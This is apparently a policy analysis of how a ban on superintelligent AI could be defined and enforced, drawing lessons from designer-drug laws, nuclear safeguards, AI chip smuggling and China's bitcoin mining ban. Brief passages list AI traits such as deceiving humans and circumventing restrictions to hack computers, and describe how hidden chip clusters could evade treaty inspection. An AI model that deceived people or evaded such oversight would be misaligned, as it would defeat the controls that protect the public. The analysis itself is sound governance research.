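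Governments first responded by adding new drugs to the list of banned substances. In 1979 a variant of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, appeared in California under the name China White. The federal government banned it two years later, but by then chemists were moving on to other variants. Britain had a similar experience after banning the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010. The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had used mephedrone in the past year fell from 4.4 per cent in 2010–11 to 1.9 per cent three years later, so the ban may well have reduced its use. But sellers immediately advertised legal replacements, and chemists who tested some of these found that most contained the newly banned drugs. The European Union's drug agency counted 24 new substances in 2009 and 101 in 2014.

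The United States tried a more general rule in 1986. The Federal Analogue Act treats a substance meant for human consumption as a banned drug if its chemical structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of a drug already banned. Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed a prosecution over alphaethyltryptamine, a stimulant, after government chemists disagreed about whether it qualified. Most other courts have upheld the Act, but trials under it tend to become contests between expert witnesses. Sellers also exploited the human-consumption requirement by labelling their drugs as bath salts or plant food. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew that the law controlled the substance, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The Court thought this requirement eased any concern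 about vagueness.

A ban on a whole chemical family has worked better against new variants. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration outlawed all close relatives of fentanyl at once by describing the chemical changes that the ban covered. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that police laboratories' reports of the newly banned relatives fell by about 90 per cent between 2016–17 and 2018–19. Deaths from synthetic opioids nevertheless rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to more than 70,000 in 2021, mostly because of illicit supplies of fentanyl itself, which was already controlled. Another family of opioids, the nitazenes, also began to spread. The new definition could only stop people from selling essentially the same drug under a new name.

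Britain and Ireland went furthest and defined banned substances by their effect. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 forbids people to make or supply anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", with up to seven years in prison. Since those words cover coffee and beer, Parliament had to exempt food, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. The government's scientific advisers had warned that the only conclusive way to prove a substance is psychoactive is to give it to people. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because the defence argued that the gas, which doctors also use, was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument two months later.

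The Home Office reviewed the Act in 2018 and found that the open trade had largely ended. Hundreds of shops had stopped selling the drugs, and the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used them in the past year had fallen from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent. Street dealers took over much of the remaining trade, and homeless people and prisoners kept using synthetic cannabis. Deaths involving the new drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018. Ireland's 2010 version closed nearly all of about 100 specialist shops within months, although prosecutors won only a few cases. The share of Irish adults who had used the drugs in the past year fell from 3.5 to 0.8 per cent in four years.

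The blanket bans failed mainly against small, hidden dealers and succeeded against shops with an address and a licence to lose. A company that trains frontier models is much more like a shop, so this record is more encouraging for supporters of an AI ban than it may sound. A narrow definition looks less promising, because the laws that chemists could not easily get around were broad, and the broadest needed exemptions for ordinary goods that everyone wanted to keep. Parliament could list coffee and beer because people had been drinking them for centuries, but a legislature would find it harder to list the harmless kinds of AI that people will want in five years.

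### Defining AI by its outcome

Some proposals for a broad ban would forbid artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that reasons as well as humans in every area, but define it by outcome, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rule has to take effect before the harm, and that a ban defined by the harm cannot do so, since extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

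A rule against AI that *could* cause extinction applies, on paper, before anyone dies. But a developer reading it cannot tell whether it covers a given project, and experts who have studied the question for years disagree widely. A developer who believes the project is safe will go ahead, and a prosecutor would have to prove the danger of something that has not happened. The Supreme Court struck down the sentencing law in *Johnson* because of this kind of uncertainty about risk.

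The post makes a better point about how companies exploit unclear laws. Multinational firms are forbidden to evade tax, so they hire advisers to find barely legal arrangements with much the same result. The lawyer reckons that they get away with perhaps 80 per cent of what the law was meant to prevent. Society can survive that, as it can survive a court mistaking manslaughter for murder, but a ban on extinction-level AI would be worthless if companies avoided 80 per cent of it. AI companies' in-house lawyers would identify the grey areas and advise on how to build in them.

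The proposed remedy is to ban the steps that lead to the danger and define them sharply. The post takes nuclear arms control as its model, citing the figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These are weaker precedents than the lawyer suggests. The plutonium and uranium figures are the amounts at which international inspectors assume a bomb has become possible, and they help to set how often and how closely inspectors look. A state that diverts 7 kilograms of plutonium still breaks its promises. The missile figure comes from an informal arrangement on exports. Still, physicists could supply such numbers for nuclear weapons because they know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas nobody knows the equivalent for superintelligence.

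The lawyer also wants strict liability, under which a company is guilty even if it meant no harm and took every care. European law already treats manufacturers of defective products this way. Developers could no longer defend themselves by saying they thought a system was safe. But in the United States, strict liability would make a vague criminal ban harder to defend, because courts that have accepted vague wording have done so partly because prosecutors had to prove that the accused knew what they were doing. A legislature can probably use strict liability only if it defines very clearly what is forbidden.

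### Defining AI by its traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Sanders and Casar, is the most developed attempt to define forbidden AI by what it can do. It would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with certain warning signs, and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within weeks. Their summary of 3 September covered any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the summary's definition would have banned a product already on sale. The bill Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September covers systems that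 beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026).

This wording is narrower, but neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist in each field. How to count domains is also unclear. Mathematics could be one domain or several hundred, so a model could be superintelligent by one count and fall well short by another.

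The second test in both versions is whether a system can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The September summary included overthrowing or undermining the American government. This test is close to a definition by outcome and has the same weakness, because nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether a system meets it. Casar used a third definition in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, describing superintelligence as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. That definition would allow a brilliant machine that people could still control, which the bill would prohibit.

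The bill's list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" would matter soonest. The bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. It would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of the six characteristics, including inside the company that made it. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and for a system to modify its own functions.

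Individuals face a maximum sentence of 20 years under the bill, and companies face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving the company. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk, so a prosecutor would not have to show that a developer wanted to create a forbidden trait.

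The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, Stan reports. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would cover work on models far behind today's best. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would also monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders.

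#### Does the bill ban AI that already exists?

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current products as soon as it took effect, although its sponsors present it as a ban on a future danger. He cites the sponsors' own press release, in which they attribute two of the forbidden traits to today's models: they can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

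Evidence from the industry supports him on research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, cites Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26 per cent of its internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. It is hard to argue that such systems lack the capacity to automate any AI research. A legislator could instead ban only systems that do at least a set share of the work, but at that speed a model might pass almost any threshold while the bill was still being debated.

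The words "greatly accelerate" might be easier to define. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's own safety policy. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI rather than, for instance, more chips. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, read her colleagues' report on the company and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

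People can define the trait with a number, but they still disagree about whether one well-documented company has reached that number, even after METR spent months investigating with unusual access. The threshold also describes the progress of a whole company, so it would be awkward to use in a law about systems. The same model might double the pace of research in a laboratory with plenty of chips and hardly change it in one with few.

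Other traits on the list are, by contrast, too easy to satisfy. A chatbot that can bluff at poker or write a convincing swindler in a short story has some capacity to deceive humans. A programming assistant that edits its own settings file modifies its functions in some sense. The drafters presumably mean something more dangerous, and a court might read the words narrowly, but a developer facing 20 years in prison would want to know that beforehand. Under the wording that Reason reports, someone outside the industry who had downloaded an open-weight model with a forbidden trait would also possess an illegal system.

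A ban based on what a model can do is also hard to reconcile with Fuller's requirement that people be able to obey the law, because a developer chooses how much compute to use but often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training. The recklessness standard helps a little, because a company that had no reason to expect a trait would have a defence. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities might also help, if developers could report an unexpected ability without confessing to a crime.

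Schlangen also complains, less persuasively, that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. American law makes it a crime to possess an unregistered grenade even if it is never used, and the LessWrong lawyer thinks the whole point of a ban is to act before the harm occurs.

Roll Call reports that Casar answered worries about breadth by saying the bill would not pause all AI. He also said that he hopes for medical breakthroughs, and that no other industry gets to set safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. The pause does leave systems below the compute threshold alone, but that doesn't answer the objection about traits. A supporter could accept that objection and reply that models which automate AI research are the ones to stop. Some people who build AI seem to take that view. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence*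 (2026) quotes endorsements from a researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But that supporter can no longer promise, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that today's chatbots could stay.

Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, AI that designs and builds better AI in repeated rounds. The existing bill uses the term once, without defining it, according to *Reason*. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute defines it as the complete automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. A law based on that definition would not cover present systems. It would also be easy to avoid, since a company could keep one employee to approve each experiment and say its research was not fully automated.

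#### A permanent ban or a high bar

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) opposes the bill, though he has long called for an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years. He was responding to the September summary, before the full text came out. He thinks a permanent ban that only Congress could lift, and that applied only in the United States, would be far too broad and would guarantee that the country fell behind. He also thinks the bill focuses on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones.

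Marcus calls the proposal naive about benchmarks, the standard tests used to measure AI, and fears that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". Any ban on traits needs tests, and somebody has to choose the questions and the pass mark. An official who wanted to favour one company could pick a test that its rival fails. The vagueness doctrine exists to prevent this kind of arbitrary enforcement, which is also possible under the Russian fraud statute that nearly every business breaks.

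Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers keep working on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build anything more powerful only after convincing a capable independent authority that they could control it. This turns the ban into a licence that is hard to get, and puts the burden on developers to prove that a system is safe, so the government would not have to prove that it is superintelligent.

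New Zealand tried the same approach with designer drugs. Its Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 allowed companies to sell a new drug if they could prove it posed no more than a low risk. Several dozen products stayed on sale under interim approvals until May 2014, when Parliament, under public pressure, cancelled the approvals and barred companies from relying on animal tests. Regulators have approved no products since. A licence that nobody can obtain works as a prohibition, and Aguirre's might too, since nobody yet knows how to give high assurance about a system more intelligent than its makers. His licence could still use a looser definition than a ban on traits, because a company unsure whether the rule covered its project could ask the authority and get an answer before anyone faced prison.

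### Defining AI by its inputs

A compute threshold is the clearest way to define what is forbidden. Engineers can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, so a company that must stay below 10^25 operations can tell in advance whether a run is allowed. Drink-driving laws work in a similar way. Impairment is hard to prove, so nearly all American states also made it an offence to drive with 0.08 per cent or more alcohol in the blood. Some drivers are dangerous below that level and a few are steady above it, but everyone can know the limit and police can check it with a machine.

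The number has to be roughly right, however, and legislators already disagree by a factor of ten. Sanders and Casar chose 10^25 for their pause. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's law on frontier models applies above 10^26, and that neither the French company Mistral nor the Canadian company Cohere, which both build general-purpose models, has trained one above that line. Alcohol affects people in much the same way from one decade to the next, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold catches less each year. The numerical limits in the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute would therefore have to be lowered repeatedly.

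People may also try to work around a numerical limit, as the chemists did when they rearranged the atoms in a banned molecule. The lawyer on LessWrong expects politicians to choose compute because it is "most measurable", and companies to adjust their methods in response. A developer might train several smaller models and combine them, use distillation to copy abilities from a larger model, or spend less compute on training and more on having the model reason at length before it answers. The drafters can count some of this towards the limit, but each addition makes the rule slightly more complicated.

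The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider. The provider can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. This flexibility suits a system of duties and fines. But under a criminal ban, a company that had stayed below the threshold could still become liable when an official later designated its model, unless the law applied designations only to future conduct.

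### Banning uses

Legislators have found it much easier to ban particular uses of AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI for social scoring, for building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, or for reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The article also forbids systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. A firm can usually tell whether it is doing one of these things without knowing how capable its model is.

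Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, and AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. An inspector can test a nudification app with a photograph in a few seconds, and hardly anyone defends the product. Koonin, who doubts that governments can restrain AI development, thought a prohibition had a chance under these conditions.

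The LessWrong lawyer worries that a ban on AGI would copy Article 5, which lets companies build a forbidden system internally and punishes violations mainly with fines. The lawyer also says that Article 5 applies only once a deployed system has done measurable harm. This overstates the weakness, because Article 5 bans scraping faces whether or not it harms anyone, and its rule on manipulation covers harm that is only likely. But the objection to allowing internal development is serious for superintelligence. If Yudkowsky is right that the danger begins when someone builds the system, a ban on selling it would come too late.

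Even for ordinary harms, a ban on certain uses of AI may have to cover the developer too. Schwab and colleagues point out that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, while the images may appear in any country where people can get the model. They examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China, up to the end of July 2026. Prohibitions on what people do with AI outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one, so that, in their words, "enforcement waits on harm". Only 22 per cent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the careful definitions tended to be in non-binding strategies and guidance.

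The survey deliberately chose places where no company builds frontier models, so governments there have an obvious reason to regulate use rather than developers. This makes it poor evidence of what laws the US or China would write. But it does show how few means other jurisdictions have of finding out whether a model has a forbidden ability. Outside the EU, none of those surveyed legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public bodies that test AI has the power to act on its findings.

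## Controlling the physical inputs: uranium, drug ingredients and AI chips

A limit on training compute is of little use unless the authorities can find the computers. Governments have had the same trouble with bombs and drugs, which are easy to hide once made, so they have often tried to control an ingredient instead. This works best when the ingredient is a choke point, meaning that producers cannot easily do without it and few enough companies supply it for governments to watch them all. Inspectors must also be able to recognise it. Under these conditions, a few hundred inspectors can do work that would otherwise need police in every city.

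Uranium meets these conditions fairly well, and drug ingredients hardly meet them at all. AI chips meet them better than uranium does during manufacturing, but much less well after they are sold.

### Fissile material

Every nuclear weapon contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody has found a substitute. Inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. That amount would take up less than half a litre, so officials concentrate on the plants that make the material. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and raising that share to weapons grade takes a large plant full of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. About a dozen countries have enrichment plants, and a limited number of firms make the equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers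 worldwide make each of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries.

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check each country's records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. The agency uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that reveal whether anyone has opened a container.

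The IAEA also keeps a database of radioactive material that governments report as lost, stolen or trafficked. Three of the 147 incidents reported for 2024 probably involved trafficking or malicious use, as did 353 of the 4,390 reported since 1993. Most incidents concern industrial or medical sources that could not fuel a bomb. In one of the largest seizures of bomb-grade uranium, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms in Prague in 1994, about a tenth of what inspectors count as enough for a bomb. The database does not include thefts that nobody noticed, but there is no public evidence that a private group ever collected enough material for a weapon.

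Control of fissile material has kept bombs from private individuals for eighty years, but it has only delayed some determined governments. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined it and then left. Iran built two enrichment plants in secret, which outsiders exposed in 2002 and 2009. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where the material was.

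### Drug ingredients

Illegal drug makers need chemicals that are also used in medicines, plastics and perfumes. Companies in many countries make these chemicals, most of which are cheap, and a chemist who can't get one can often start from another. Drug makers need only tiny quantities by the standards of the chemical industry. Americans are thought to use only a few tonnes of pure illegal fentanyl a year.

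Officials have done best where the trade briefly had a choke point. In May 1995 the American authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the ingredients for the country's methamphetamine. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that in California the drug's price then rose from about $30 to $100 a gram, its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent, and hospital admissions involving it fell by half. But manufacturers found new suppliers. The price was back to normal within four months, and most of the other measures had largely returned to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

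In the mid-2000s, American states extended controls to shops by restricting sales of cold medicines containing an ingredient that small laboratories used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found that these laws cut the number of laboratories by about 36 per cent but had no detectable effect on how much of the drug people used, because large producers in Mexico made up the difference. Mexico restricted the same ingredient in 2008, but within a few years the producers had switched to a different one. American deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from about 2,000 in 2011 to more than 32,000 in 2021, though many of those people had also taken opioids.

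Even a good choke point may hold only until someone finds a new supplier or recipe. Methamphetamine makers did so within months, or at most a few years. A country cut off from advanced AI chips would need much longer.

### How few companies make AI chips

The American company Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips but does not make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines those plants need to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, and two or three companies dominate that market. Belfield concludes that this supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material, because many of its steps have only one to three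 companies.

China has the best chance of building an alternative. Its leading designer of AI chips, Huawei, plans large improvements by 2030, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. American export controls have given China a strong reason to finish it, so the choke point may not last the decades that some supporters of a ban have in mind.

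Controlling the factories would also do nothing about chips already sold. These are usually counted in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate that the leading designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total.

Nobody can hide the largest AI data centers from satellites or the local electricity company. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings designed to draw about 1.2 gigawatts in total, slightly more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Belfield calculated in 2024 that a training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts and tens of millions of chips. But a single H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, needs only about 1.4 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hair dryer. Whether inspectors can find chips therefore depends on how many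 are in one place.

### A treaty to gather the chips

The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, applies the nuclear model to chips. The United States and China would lead it, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. The treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold for the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill. It would limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations.

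Developers could still do medium-sized runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, under supervision. They would have to hand over their code and give access to their data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The technical body could also make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical systems and self-driving cars.

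The rules on chips are meant to make these limits enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have anything to declare. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Officials would track each new chip from the factory to its installation site, and countries outside the treaty would normally get none.

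Counting chips is not enough, because a declared site could still run a forbidden training job. Inspectors would therefore work on site, using cameras and measuring power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's claims. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Security features on the chips could eventually replace some of this monitoring, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take another two to five years to develop. People could keep using existing AI models throughout.

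Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because a cluster that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The same arithmetic applies to bigger clusters if we generously assume they are just as efficient. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily the authorities could find each size of cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Chance of finding it |
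|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | 200 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | Below this size, perhaps quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

Someone with 1,000 undeclared chips could break the treaty in less than two weeks, and the inspectors might never know. The same person would need three years for a training run of 10^26 operations, which is closer to what companies use for frontier models. The treaty would therefore prevent large violations much better than small ones.

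Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low partly for this reason. They think models trained with 10^24 operations are not dangerous with current methods, so a few small violations should not matter. But that safety margin shrinks as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, so the draft would also restrict research. In *Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if powerful AI became trainable on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to stop it would have to become onerous and "would fail more quickly".

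### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how well governments can control access to chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, or roughly as much as the American laboratory xAI had at the time. If one owner could connect them all, the chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under half an hour.

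The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. It gave a median of about 530,000, but depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, which Epoch AI based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by what each probably sells, and gave a median of about 700,000. It uses earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, so the two methods together are not fully independent of previous estimates.

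CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

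American prosecutors have brought several large cases. In August 2025 they charged two people in California over shipments that allegedly continued for almost three years. In March 2026 they accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of the three, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Also in October, federal agents arrested the owner of another California business on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

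Prosecutions like these may deter others, but they come late. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, notes that investigators in the California cases worked out where the goods had gone only months or years afterwards. *Why a research ban?* estimates that outlawing the publication of new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, and leaves the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Even that much deterrence might not be enough for chips, since the Super Micro indictment attributes $2.5 billion of diverted goods to a scheme with three defendants.

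#### Would a treaty do better than export controls?

The smuggling figures are a poor test of the draft treaty in one respect, because American officials inspect exported chips only occasionally, whereas the treaty would keep declared sites under continuous inspection. AsiaOne reports that in the Super Micro case, a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that had allegedly already gone to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume somebody can check who is using a chip after the sale and detect its diversion through other countries, but do not provide a way to do either.

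Chinese law does not forbid selling smuggled chips, so a dealer in Shenzhen can sell them openly today, and the buyer can install them in an ordinary data centre. If China joined the treaty, its own police would be looking for those chips. The treaty would also cover renting chips in another country, which export controls mostly permit. ChinaTalk puts China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a large part of that is in data centres abroad that Chinese customers use over the internet.

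However, inspectors would start without knowing where a large number of chips were. A government that had benefited from smuggling might declare all of these chips or keep some back in case the treaty failed. Scher and colleagues expect the two leading powers to suspect each other of hiding chips, and admit that their methods may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines its own declaration.

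Price also matters, because smugglers earn more when a barrier creates a wider gap between prices on its two sides, as trade economists have long observed. Smuggled AI servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. The effect was visible in April 2025, when the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. Over the next three months, more than $1 billion of smuggled AI chips reached China, the Financial Times reported. After Washington lifted the restriction in July, black-market demand seemed to fall. In January 2026 the United States loosened its rules further and began to consider licences for stronger chips, with a cap on total sales.

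A treaty could widen or narrow the gap. If it stopped chip production, which Scher and colleagues mention as a fallback, existing chips would become more valuable and so more tempting to steal. Under their main proposal, factories would keep producing chips, and a company that only wanted to run a chatbot could do so at a monitored site without paying a smuggler. This would remove most of the black-market demand for chips for lawful uses. The remaining buyers, some of them very rich, would want to train something forbidden, which no monitored site would let them do at any price.

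### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In June 2021 China tried to abolish a profitable computing industry that uses a great deal of electricity. It was then the leading country for Bitcoin mining, which it banned, citing financial risk and wasted energy. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Whoever solves it first adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record and receives new bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning depends on its hashrate, the number of guesses it makes per second.

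China's share of the world's bitcoin mining was already falling before the ban, from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), which uses data that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected from groups of miners. The ban still had a dramatic effect. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the world's total hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June and that declared mining in mainland China fell to practically nothing in July and August.

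China's reported share of Bitcoin mining jumped back to 22.3 per cent in September 2021 and was 21.1 per cent the following January. Miners could hardly have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many of them never stopped and hid their locations until they felt safer. The reported fall to zero was therefore partly a measurement error. Anyone who checks compliance with an AI treaty by asking operators what they are running should expect similar errors.

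Bitcoin mining in China has continued despite the 2021 ban. At the end of 2025 the country ranked third in the world, with 14.1 per cent of global hashrate, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the revival to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces. China's share slipped to about 12 per cent in 2026, but not necessarily because enforcement improved. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* for the third quarter of 2026 describes a slump that is pushing less efficient machines offline everywhere, and investors moving their money from mining to AI.

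A country's Bitcoin mining can also grow while its share of the world total falls. Cambridge measured about 30 exahashes per second in China in September 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), and Hashrate Index estimated about 145 at the end of 2025. The two organisations count differently, and newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so the number of machines has grown much less than the number of guesses, if at all. Even so, after four years of prohibition by a government with few legal constraints on its police, illegal miners in China were probably doing several times as much computing as just after the ban.

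The ban also failed to reduce global mining for long. The global hashrate had almost recovered by December 2021 and set a record two months later. The American share rose from 16.8 per cent in April 2021 to 35.4 per cent in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent. This supports Yudkowsky's argument that stopping AI in one place mostly moves it elsewhere.

Supporters of an AI ban can fairly reply that China did not use the choke point it had. A few Chinese companies make most of the world's bitcoin-mining machines, and the government let them keep selling the machines after it banned mining. The draft treaty, by contrast, would track AI chips from the factory. China also had less reason to search hard, because an illegal bitcoin mine wastes electricity but does not threaten the state. The ban still cut the country's share of bitcoin mining from 46 per cent to about 21, which might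 satisfy a government worried about its power supply but would fail Yudkowsky's much stricter standard.

### Spreading the work over many sites

Mining is also easier to hide than AI training because mining machines need very little contact with each other. A miner can put ten machines in each of a hundred places and earn about as much as from a thousand in one. A frontier training run is harder to split up. The model is too big for one chip, so thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and must continually combine their results before any can go on. Developers therefore pack the chips close together and link them with very fast cables.

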